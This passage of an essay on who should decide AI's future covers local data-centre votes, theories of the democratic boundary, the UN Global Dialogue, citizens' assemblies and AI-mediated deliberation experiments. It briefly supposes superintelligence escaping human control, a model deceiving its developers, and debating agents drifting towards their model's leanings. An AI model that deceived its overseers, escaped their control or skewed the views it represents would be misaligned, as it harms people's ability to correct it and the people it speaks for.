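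Defenders can reply that enough local refusals would make computing power scarce and slow the whole industry. The 2026 votes are far too few for that, since the United States has more than 35,000 municipal and township governments. Scarcity would also help companies that already have data centres. The National Law Review article tells developers that new limits may let existing sites charge higher rents. Such a slowdown could protect the biggest AI companies from competitors without giving anybody a say in which models those companies build.

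A stronger reply is that local fights can grow into state and national ones. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas in November 2026, has called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre projects until the state has stricter rules. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that backers of a proposed statewide ban in Ohio on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July, but are aiming for November 2027. Like a town, a state can't stop a company from training models elsewhere, but it can stop a developer from playing its towns off against one another.

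Critics also worry that well-organised places push burdens onto others. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight. The company had been running gas turbines there without air permits, and said it didn't need them for temporary equipment. In July 2025, after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. For its second data centre in the area, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

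Data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, according to Mother Jones, so refusals by richer towns could make an unfair distribution worse. But poorer places can organise too. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 percent of voters chose to restrict data centres. Groups can also make organising easier for one another, as when the group in Mandan borrowed a limit that had worked elsewhere. Organising still takes time and money, which companies can spare more easily than residents. Swartz told Thornton and Ford he wasn't sure he had the energy for another campaign.

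The hardest objection is that people can withhold only what somebody needs. Studios needed writers in 2023, but a platform could replace its Kenyan labellers within weeks, and a person with no job and no land near a proposed site has little to withhold. Workers who are useful today may also lose their bargaining power as AI learns to do their jobs.

Workers who may lose their bargaining power to AI have good reason to use it early and to exchange it for rights that last longer. The Hollywood writers' contract ran only until May 2026, so their union had to defend its gains in the next round of bargaining. A law that required companies to negotiate before replacing people with AI would protect workers who could no longer win a strike, as long as voters kept the law in place. Workers also keep their votes when their labour loses its value, though data workers in Nairobi can use theirs only to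 press Kenya's government.

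## Who counts as the public

A data worker in Nairobi has no vote on what OpenAI or the American government does. That is unfair only if she belongs to the public that ought to decide. Most proposals for giving the public a say over AI, including the Statement on Superintelligence, don't define who belongs to it. The people who voted on data centres in November 2026 were those who lived within borders drawn long before.

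### Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A democracy cannot settle who may take part by holding a vote, as the American political theorist Frederick Whelan explained in 1983. Someone would first have to decide who may vote on membership, and putting that question to a vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Suppose Americans vote on whether to include Indians in a referendum on superintelligence, and they refuse. If Indians had also voted, the result would probably have been the opposite, since they outnumber Americans by more than four to one. Each result would be democratic within the group that voted, but neither would show that the right group had voted.

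Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't determine the boundaries of a democracy. In practice, wars, treaties and colonial officials drew most of them. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius agreed in 2005 that no vote can settle these boundaries, but he treated democracy as an ideal about who should have influence, as well as a method of deciding. People can therefore appeal to the ideal to criticise an electorate, as campaigners for women's suffrage did when only men could vote.

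### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle is the best-known version of such an ideal. Its simplest form gives a vote to everyone whom the decision actually affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If only Americans vote on building superintelligence and they vote no, Kenyans face no new danger, so leaving them out looks harmless. If Americans vote yes, Kenyans share the danger and should have had a vote, so nobody can know whether the right people are voting until the votes are counted.

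Goodin would include everyone whose interests might be affected by any available option, or by any other option that voters could put on the agenda. This would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. He accepts this as an ideal, but it would take something like a world government. As a fallback, he suggests that a country that decides alone should limit what it does to outsiders or compensate them for the harm.

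In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will matter enormously to all of them, but none gets a vote on whom she marries. A frontier developer might say that training a model is likewise its own business. But the woman only withholds something her suitors had no right to, while the developer may put strangers in danger. If that reply is right, people whom a decision endangers have a stronger claim to a say than people who merely miss out on a benefit.

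Equal votes also seem odd when people have unequal stakes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to what she stands to gain or lose. A translator whose job is at risk would then have more influence over decisions about a language model than someone who uses it for recipes. This is fairer in principle, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

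### The all-subjected principle

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which holds that people have a claim to a say only over a power that governs them. A French tax on wine may hurt an importer in Ohio, but only people in France have to pay it or face punishment. On this view, a government needs its people's authorisation because it forces them to obey rules they may disagree with. Merely affecting someone's interests doesn't create the same need. The principle fits existing elections better than Goodin's does, although most countries exclude resident foreigners, who also have to obey the law.

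Defining the public as everyone subject to a state's force can still produce a large electorate. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that because states use force against outsiders at their borders, they owe foreigners as well as citizens a democratic justification for their border rules. He concluded that the public has no outer limit in principle.

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, replied that a border guard stops a migrant from doing one thing but leaves her other options open, whereas coercion forces a person to do something specific. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009) he added that democracy needs citizens who trust one another enough to deliberate and to accept defeat. People who share a nation often have that trust, but the world's eight billion people may not. Miller thinks nations have duties to outsiders, but he doesn't think these include giving them a vote.

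### A model trained in one country and used in 150

If a company trains a model in California and people use it in 150 countries, the all-affected principle gives all those users a claim to a say over it. It gives the same claim to affected people who never use the model, such as a translator who loses clients to it. These claims would be slight when the company is choosing the model's tone, but people everywhere would have a strong claim when it is deciding whether to release a model that might help somebody make a pathogen.

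By a narrow version of the all-subjected principle, most of those people have no claim on the company or on Washington. American law binds the company but not a user in Nairobi, who can stop using the model whenever she likes. On this view, she should take her complaint to Kenya's government, which can regulate or ban the model but can't make a Californian company train it differently. If a Kenyan ministry used the model to decide who received benefits, she would be subject to its judgements, and her government would have little influence over how the developer had shaped them.

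American limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad fall between the two principles. Abizadeh's reasoning might entitle people in the restricted countries to a justification for the limits. By Miller's reasoning, the American government would only be preventing a purchase, not coercing them.

The two principles give more similar answers about superintelligence. If it escaped human control, it could kill people or rule them, and they would then be as subject to a power as anyone can be. A defender of the narrow view can object that people who only risk subjection are not yet subject to anything, but a government that drafted soldiers by lottery would owe a justification to everyone in the draw, not only those it picked. So the choice of principle matters a lot for jobs and culture but much less for extinction, where both principles support including nearly everyone.

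### How the boundary decides the result

The choice of electorate can reverse a result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 percent of country A's 300 million people want to build superintelligence, as do 40 percent of country B's 1,400 million. Supporters are a majority in A, but across both countries they number 770 million out of 1,700 million, or about 45 percent.

| Who decides | Support for building | Result |
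|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70% | Yes |
| B alone | 40% | No |
| Everyone, with one vote each | 45% | No |
| Each country, with one vote | 1 of 2 | Tie |
| Average of the two national percentages | 55% | Yes |
| Average weighted by the square root of population | 49.5% | No, just |

The last rule adapts a compromise that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for a world assembly, in which large countries would have more weight than small ones, but less than in proportion to their populations. Each of these rules treats people equally in some sense and could be called democratic.

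A's citizens could hardly win the pooled vote by persuading one another, because about 97 percent of them would have to favour building if opinion in B stayed the same. But the vote would pass if support in B rose from 40 to 46 percent. A's government would therefore have a strong reason to prefer a national vote, and B's a global one, so neither is a neutral judge of who should take part.

One solution is to require a majority in both countries, much as Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to change its constitution. People in B would then not have to accept a danger they had voted against, but sick people in A would have to wait for cures that most of their compatriots were willing to take risks for.

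### Seats for states at the United Nations

The closest thing to a global public in AI policy is a meeting of governments, the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, set it up in August 2025, along with a scientific panel to inform it. Camelli and de Mooij, researchers at New York University, wrote in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that existing international initiatives on AI left out 118 countries. More than 150 countries had no major computing hub for AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

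The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 1,000 organisations and more than 3,000 people in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs had spoken of 2,200 participants, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), while the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, put the number above 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Many of the governments that attended had no frontier developer of their own.

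However, the Dialogue they took part in was for discussion rather than negotiation, according to Camelli and de Mooij, who also note that the UN set aside no new money for it in its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, records broad agreement on points few governments would dispute: AI has both promise and risks, poorer countries need more computing power and skills, AI must respect human rights, and nobody can govern it alone. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The centre had earlier remarked in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including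 every country makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue invited written views from anyone and received more than 1,500, or about one for every five million people. Governments were the only group that put help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). People who write to the UN aren't typical of their countries, so this difference doesn't show that the governments misjudged their citizens. But it is a reason to doubt that giving each state a seat is enough to represent every important view.

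The UN selected the scientific panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. The members come from every region but serve in a personal capacity, so a panellist from Nigeria doesn't represent Nigerians. The panel's job is to supply evidence, which it must present at each Dialogue. Its preliminary report found that companies still make the critical decisions about training data, safety and release largely outside public oversight, according to *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026).

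### What civil society said of its access

Hickok and colleagues, who run a project that helps groups from the global majority take part in AI governance, praised the Dialogue's commitment to inclusion but saw "a glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose. Five coalitions of civil society groups were more critical in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They said women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and other participants had few chances to talk directly with governments.

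Their requests indicate what keeps people out. They asked the UN to help participants from poorer countries get visas, to confirm speakers in advance, and to make any panel changes at least two weeks beforehand. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who couldn't attend or couldn't get a turn to speak. A small organisation from Malawi that pays for its own flights needs these measures more than Google does, and they cost little compared with computing centres.

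Campaign groups have an interest in getting themselves more speaking time, but Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, agreed that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) describes the 8 July meeting where she said this. Some organisations there said they had had no chance to engage at all, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

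Two networks, of 45 and 26 organisations from the global majority, also sent the Dialogue a joint statement on the dominance of American and Chinese companies, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Nobody elected these networks either. They can point out what governments have missed, but they can't consent on behalf of a Kenyan who has never heard of them.

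### The Citizens' Track and its docking points

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign published a white paper on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened, proposing a way to connect such a person to the UN. Its supporters want communities around the world to hold their own assemblies on AI, in their own languages and by their own customs. Intermediary organisations would then take the results to the forums where governments discuss AI. Landemore and Tang, by contrast, want a single global assembly to act as a witness between rivals.

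The campaigners call the connections "docking points". Without one, an assembly can write an excellent report that diplomats have no reason to read. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies gives the examples of public input before the organisers set the agenda and slots on the main programme. He also wants someone to track how public input has shaped the discussion and tell the people who contributed. For the 2026 meeting he suggested smaller steps, such as letting assembly members question experts in Geneva by live video.

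The campaign has precedents. In 2023 the People's Panel on AI spent four days following Britain's AI Safety Summit, questioned some of the experts who had attended, and wrote its own recommendations. The campaigners' case book covers more than 80 public exercises on AI in the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). But these exercises asked different people different questions, so nobody can combine their results into a single measure of world opinion.

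Hundreds of new assemblies would raise the same difficulty. Suppose groups hold 200 assemblies in country A and 50 in country B, and each assembly matches opinion in its own country. If the organisers weighted every assembly equally, they could report 64 percent support for building superintelligence when only 45 percent of the people in the two countries wanted it. Richer places with more nonprofits would probably hold more assemblies. The organisers could weight the results by population, or report the arguments people made without the totals. The second option better suits a docking point, which is meant to get ideas onto an agenda rather than count votes.

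A docking point on its own would also reach only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, since governments could listen and then do nothing. But an assembly that only suggests topics doesn't need authority over the people outside it, so Lafont's objection to blind deference hardly applies.

### The 2027 meetings

The campaign wants points of connection to two meetings in 2027, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The first is the second UN Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea, which has more than 50 million people, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 60,000, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The other is the next summit in a separate series on AI, which Switzerland hosts in Geneva on 21 and 22 June.

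The New York meeting has more at stake than the first Dialogue did. The new co-chairs have to hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, and the results will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Governments will negotiate these understandings among themselves, so a slot on the programme in May may come too late for the public to influence them. Public input would be most useful earlier, while the co-chairs are still choosing themes.

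That leaves the campaign little time, and Davies wrote at the end of July that its next steps had no dedicated budget (Connected by Data, *tim weeknotes*, 2026). In September the campaigners were still designing a toolkit for running assemblies, with workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington. A few well-run assemblies before May seem more realistic than hundreds. Moving from Geneva to New York also makes the request for help with visas more urgent, because most campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America will need US visas to attend.

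The campaign may find Geneva easier. The Swiss foreign ministry helped pay for its early work, and one of the ministry's advisers said that organisers would bring in civil society from the outset by connecting existing communities. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, the summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors won't have undue influence over it. Being invited doesn't give people a part in setting the agenda, but the Swiss government can decide whether to give them one without the agreement of 163 delegations.

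### People who don't exist yet

People who haven't been born can't take part, although a decision about superintelligence might matter more to them than to anyone alive. It is hard to say which of them the decision affects, because it partly determines who will exist. If everybody dies in 2040, for example, nobody will be born afterwards to have been wronged. Goodin's wider version of the all-affected principle counts people whom any option might affect, so it seems to include people who might be born.

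If future people count as part of the public, their numbers could overwhelm everyone else's. Longtermists hold that the long-run future matters most. In defending a strong version of this view in 2021, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that at least 10^24 people can be expected to live in the future. If each counts equally, the eight billion people alive today are about one in 125 trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 100 trillion would save 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people now living.

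Voters can consider future people when they vote without taking power from anyone. But future people can't vote, so any votes reserved for them would go to living trustees. If a parliament of 100 gave 50 seats to people appointed to speak for the future, living voters would choose only half of it, and whoever appointed the trustees would gain the power the voters had lost. The same happens informally when a company or foundation overrides what people want because it believes it is protecting trillions of descendants.

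Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, made the best-known criticism of this kind in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, had developed around a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines longtermism with the beliefs that technology should transform human beings and that a future with more happy people is better. The usual definition of existential risk includes these values, so a peaceful world that chose to stop developing technology might count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp also warned that people who believe so much value is at stake may come to accept drastic measures, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what sort of future it should have, to consider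 a wider range of moral views, and to let democratic processes decide which risks to take.

One longtermist reply is that future people are the largest group without a voice, so a majority of the living can act like an elite towards them. MacAskill and Tyler John have proposed permanent citizens' assemblies to consider the interests of future generations, which suggests that longtermism doesn't have to be undemocratic.

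In a 2023 paper on how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that a democratic government can't base its policy on strong longtermism, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They also thought that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on safety. For example, a programme that cut the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 340,000 American lives on average. At $10 million a life, close to the figures American agencies use, that would be worth $3.4 trillion to Americans alone.

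This reply concedes much of what Cremer and Kemp wanted, at least for public policy. Their criticism of the research is weaker. Scholars don't have to hold typical opinions, and a moral view isn't wrong just because few people share it, as the early opponents of slavery showed. Unrepresentative views become a problem of legitimacy when the people who hold them make decisions for others. In Cremer and Kemp's experience, research and money can be close. They wrote that they had lost friends and mentors in disputes over the paper, including over whether it would put off funders.

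Giving future people more weight wouldn't always go against what most living people want. It generally favours caution, as did most respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll. The old and the sick would lose most, and trustees for future people would have the least reason to listen to them.

Some governments have considered future people without giving anyone votes on their behalf. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as though they lived there in 2060. They tended to choose harder and longer-term projects than residents who spoke for the present, though the groups were small and the participants knew what role they were supposed to play.

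## Whether ordinary people can judge well and in time

People who would leave AI to its developers say that the public would decide badly and too late. These objections are often made together, but they need different evidence, because an assembly that takes a year might judge very well, while a chatbot could collect a million careless opinions within days.

When laypeople judge a factual question, such as whether a bacterium can survive outside a laboratory, later research can show whether they were right. How much risk a town should accept has no right answer, so the evidence has to come from how people reached their view, for instance whether they understood both sides and whether a second group, given the same question, would agree. The evidence on speed consists mostly of dates, which show when the answer came and whether anyone could still act on it.

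### The Cambridge review board

The best-documented test of lay judgement comes from genetic engineering. After scientists at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA research, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at P3, the second-strictest of four containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that Harvard announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a weekly paper in June 1976 and called hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 on 7 July for a three-month pause in P3 and P4 experiments. It also asked for a board to review the research.

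In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the review board's members. Some people had advised him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. He rejected this, reasoning that the city had the problem only because scientists disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. So he picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a businessman who had once been mayor.

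He did not choose the members by lot. They included the city's health commissioner and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, but according to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research.

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Members could hire consultants with his approval, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and take questions from residents. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. That is roughly three times as long as the Swiss assembly on AI had. The board modelled itself on a court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

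In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded it. Researchers at P3 would have to use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The city would forbid P4 work and set up its own biohazards committee. In February the council rejected Vellucci's total ban and then unanimously adopted all eight of the board's proposals, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

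Scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the board required the weakened strain at P3, which he thought would have been enough to make P4 experiments safe. But David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere.

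The board's factual judgment has held up, since experts came to agree that the research was safe. If anything, the board was too cautious. But George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate "completely ignored" the possibility of deliberate misuse. The expert witnesses had argued mainly about accidents. A lay panel that relies on experts to list the dangers will probably overlook any that the experts leave out.

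In *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, Leber (2025) thinks historians have turned Cambridge into a legend. The scientists who had already been arguing inside Harvard also dominated the public debate, and Harvard and MIT ran a publicity campaign that included letters to Vellucci from Nobel laureates. Leber also repeats a criticism from 1979 that the board lacked the technical expertise to assess the risks. Sheldon Krimsky, one of the historians Leber accuses of adding to the legend, had sat on the board.

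These are good reasons to distrust romanticized accounts, but the board did change the NIH rules, which it probably would not have done if it had simply deferred to its most eminent witnesses. It added a requirement for a weakened strain, taken from a University of Michigan study, because members expected the NIH to move some P4 experiments down to P3 and wanted an extra precaution that put little burden on researchers. So the members could compare proposals from experts and give a sensible reason for choosing one, which is about what people expect of a jury. This doesn't show that members such as the nun and the engineer could have written containment rules from scratch.

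The strict rules didn't drive the research away, either. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the rules helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Scheffler found that internal documents from Biogen, which was choosing a site in 1980, describe Cambridge as preferable because the city had already settled the argument, while nearby towns might still start one. Biogen also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, so the rules don't fully explain its choice.

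### Polling people before and after they deliberate

Eight residents can't show how a whole country would judge. To find that out, organisers can use a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed in the late 1980s. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read a briefing, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then answer the questionnaire again.

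Meta has sponsored several deliberative forums on AI. In October 2023, after its forum on harassment in virtual reality, the company and its partners asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States what principles should guide chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes a forum the company convened a year later on how AI agents should personalise what they do for users.

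The Behavioral Insights Team, which helped to run the 2023 forum, says such forums produce informed, high-quality discussion, but it was judging its own work. The share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 percent before the forum to more than half afterwards, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report. These figures alone don't show a large shift, because one or two people changing their minds could have produced the rise.

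MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary for the advertising trade, took the result as a sign that the industry could win people over with public-service announcements and ad campaigns. That is a reasonable conclusion for an advertiser, but it also shows why shifts in opinion like this one are hard to interpret, since good information and good marketing can have the same effect.

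The US Public Assembly on High-Risk AI met by videoconference for eight days in 2023. Its 40 members, randomly selected from American adults, came from 21 states. They questioned eight computer scientists and ethicists about systems that use health records, images of faces, browsing histories and government data. Zhang (2024), one of the organisers, reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that members saw trade-offs, such as between better diagnoses and mistakes that harm marginalised groups. More members held developers and organisations that use AI responsible for its harms than held individual users responsible, and most wanted government agencies and courts to decide who was responsible. They also agreed that a system that violates someone's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct".

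The members reached that last conclusion themselves, and it would be a respectable position in an ethics seminar. But it's quite general, and they didn't have to say how many wrong arrests would be too many for a face-recognition system that also helps police solve murders.

### Why knowing more is not judging better

Nearly all the members of the US assembly said afterwards that they knew enough to explain AI to others. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, so a quiz would have been better evidence. But it would test only what the organisers had put in the briefing. If the briefing left out the risk that a model might deceive its developers, members could get full marks and still have no view on that risk.

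Two people can also learn the same facts and weigh them differently. Someone who learns that a model helps doctors find tumours but sometimes invents a diagnosis still has to decide how many invented diagnoses are tolerable. Technical knowledge doesn't settle that, as Dahl argued about the guardians of nuclear policy. So a rise in quiz scores answers the objection that lay people don't know what they are talking about, but it doesn't show that they judge well.

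Organisers could test participants' judgement more directly by giving half of them each wording of Kahneman and Tversky's question about the two disease programmes, before and after they deliberate. If discussion improves judgement, the gap between the two halves should shrink. Organisers could also put one question to several panels and have critics of AI brief some of them and enthusiasts brief the others. If the panels still agreed, that would be good evidence that the briefings hadn't decided the result.

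Small panels would sometimes disagree by chance. Suppose 60 percent of a country would favour a rule if everyone had studied it. A random panel of 40 would still fail to reach a majority for it about 13 percent of the time, while a random sample of 400 almost never would. Holding several assemblies on the same question would reduce this problem but multiply the cost.

Anyone who applies these tests to the public should also apply them to the people who decide now. Kahneman and Tversky's sophisticated respondents made errors of judgment too, and nobody has shown that a company's board would judge better than 40 people who had spent eight days on the question.

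### How long it takes

The Cambridge board reported five months after Sullivan appointed it. That was soon enough only because the council had paused the riskier experiments and extended the pause twice, until it passed its ordinance on 7 February 1977. The pause hardly delayed Harvard, whose new laboratory wouldn't be ready before May, but MIT already had laboratories ready.

A panel on AI would have no such guarantee. Meta held its forum on chatbots in October 2023 and published the results the following April. Developers now often release new models faster than that. If each company fears that its rivals won't wait, a panel that needs six months can't decide whether to release a particular model. It could still set a limit on risk for all models in advance, since people's views on acceptable risk don't have to change with every release.

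Landemore would prefer assemblies meeting in person in as many countries as possible, but doubts that there is time. In August 2026 she proposed doing things in a different order:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a short interim statement and show where regions disagree. People in Western countries might stress individual privacy, for example, while Africans and Indians might care more about development and control of their countries' data.
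2. People would then deliberate with each other online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They could correct or replace parts of the first draft.
3. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

At least the interim statement would be ready if powerful AI arrives sooner than expected, and the slower stages would follow if there is more time. Planning in stages is sensible when nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. The first stage looks feasible, since Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in a week.

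Landemore concedes that the first stage would draw on an unrepresentative part of humanity. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without throwing the constitutions away. But the US Constitution, which took effect in 1789, didn't protect women's right to vote until 1920. Her reply works for rules that people can revise, such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, but not for a decision to build superintelligence, because a global assembly that met three years later might be unable to reverse it.

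Large numbers don't make volunteers representative. In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. A chatbot interviewing a few thousand randomly chosen people, with help for those who don't use AI, would be faster and represent the world better than the same chatbot interviewing 50 million volunteers. The argument for asking everyone is that more people would get the chance to speak.

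Companies' reluctance may slow public participation more than the technology does. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it led to nothing close to the scale OpenAI could reach.

### Letting AI run the discussion

A human facilitator can look after only a small group at a time, so online deliberation among millions of people would need AI to do much of the facilitation. Researchers call this AI-mediated deliberation. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team described in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought the better argument should prevail over power.

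Each member of a small group first writes down an opinion. The system drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the one with the best predicted rankings. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often prefer the results to statements written by human mediators.

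People still have to write their own opinions and criticisms, which limits how many discussions they can join. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system that removes this limit. An AI agent interviews a person about a subject and then argues for them in a debate with other people's agents, while another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round of debate.

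They recruited 746 Americans, who matched the population in age, sex, race and politics, to divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the choices included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data. Everyone tried three procedures in random order, each on a different topic:

| Procedure | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
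|---|---|
| Joining the discussion in person | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Telling a single AI model, which then wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 percent comes from a questionnaire people filled in after each procedure. By the study's effect sizes, agents closed about 58 percent of the gap when people compared the three procedures directly, and 40 percent in the ratings they gave during the discussions.

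In the "in person" discussion, the other four participants were AI agents playing invented people. Anthis and colleagues found the volunteers evenly split on whether they would rather send an agent or talk to other humans, though none of them had talked to other humans in the study. The volunteers came from an online survey platform, and those who already used AI more were more satisfied with every procedure.

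The study measured whether people liked the procedure and thought it fair, not whether the budgets were any good. People who joined the discussion moved an average of 15.4 percent of the budget between priorities afterwards, compared with 13.9 percent for people who sent an agent. The difference is small, but it is a discouraging sign about judgement, because people gain from deliberation partly by hearing objections to their own views, and those who send an agent may miss that benefit.

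### Which views survive

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. They scored how similar the budget a person wanted was to the one the group adopted. If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities and the group gave each 25 percent, the score would be 80 out of 100, because 20 percent of the money would have to move.

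Agents won budgets closer to their person's wishes when that person told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state numbers. Speaking later also helped. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large gained less. So a person who knew these tactics, or could afford a better model, would have more influence than others. Four in five of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to speak, but haven't tested that. A limit on message length would be an obvious addition.

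Minority views face a different danger, because models tend to shift all views towards the middle of what they have learned. Landemore acknowledges that models compress the world's moral diversity. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents given different political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. In their own first experiment, agents held 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. They agreed so quickly that every discussion stopped at the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the wording. The agents disagreed only when they had to divide a budget.

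This is a serious concern for the first stage of Landemore's plan, which aims for a minimal statement that most people endorse. Nearly everyone might endorse "AI should benefit humanity", whether they want to ban AI or sell it. Organizers would learn more by asking people to choose between things they want, such as getting cures sooner and taking more time to make AI safe.

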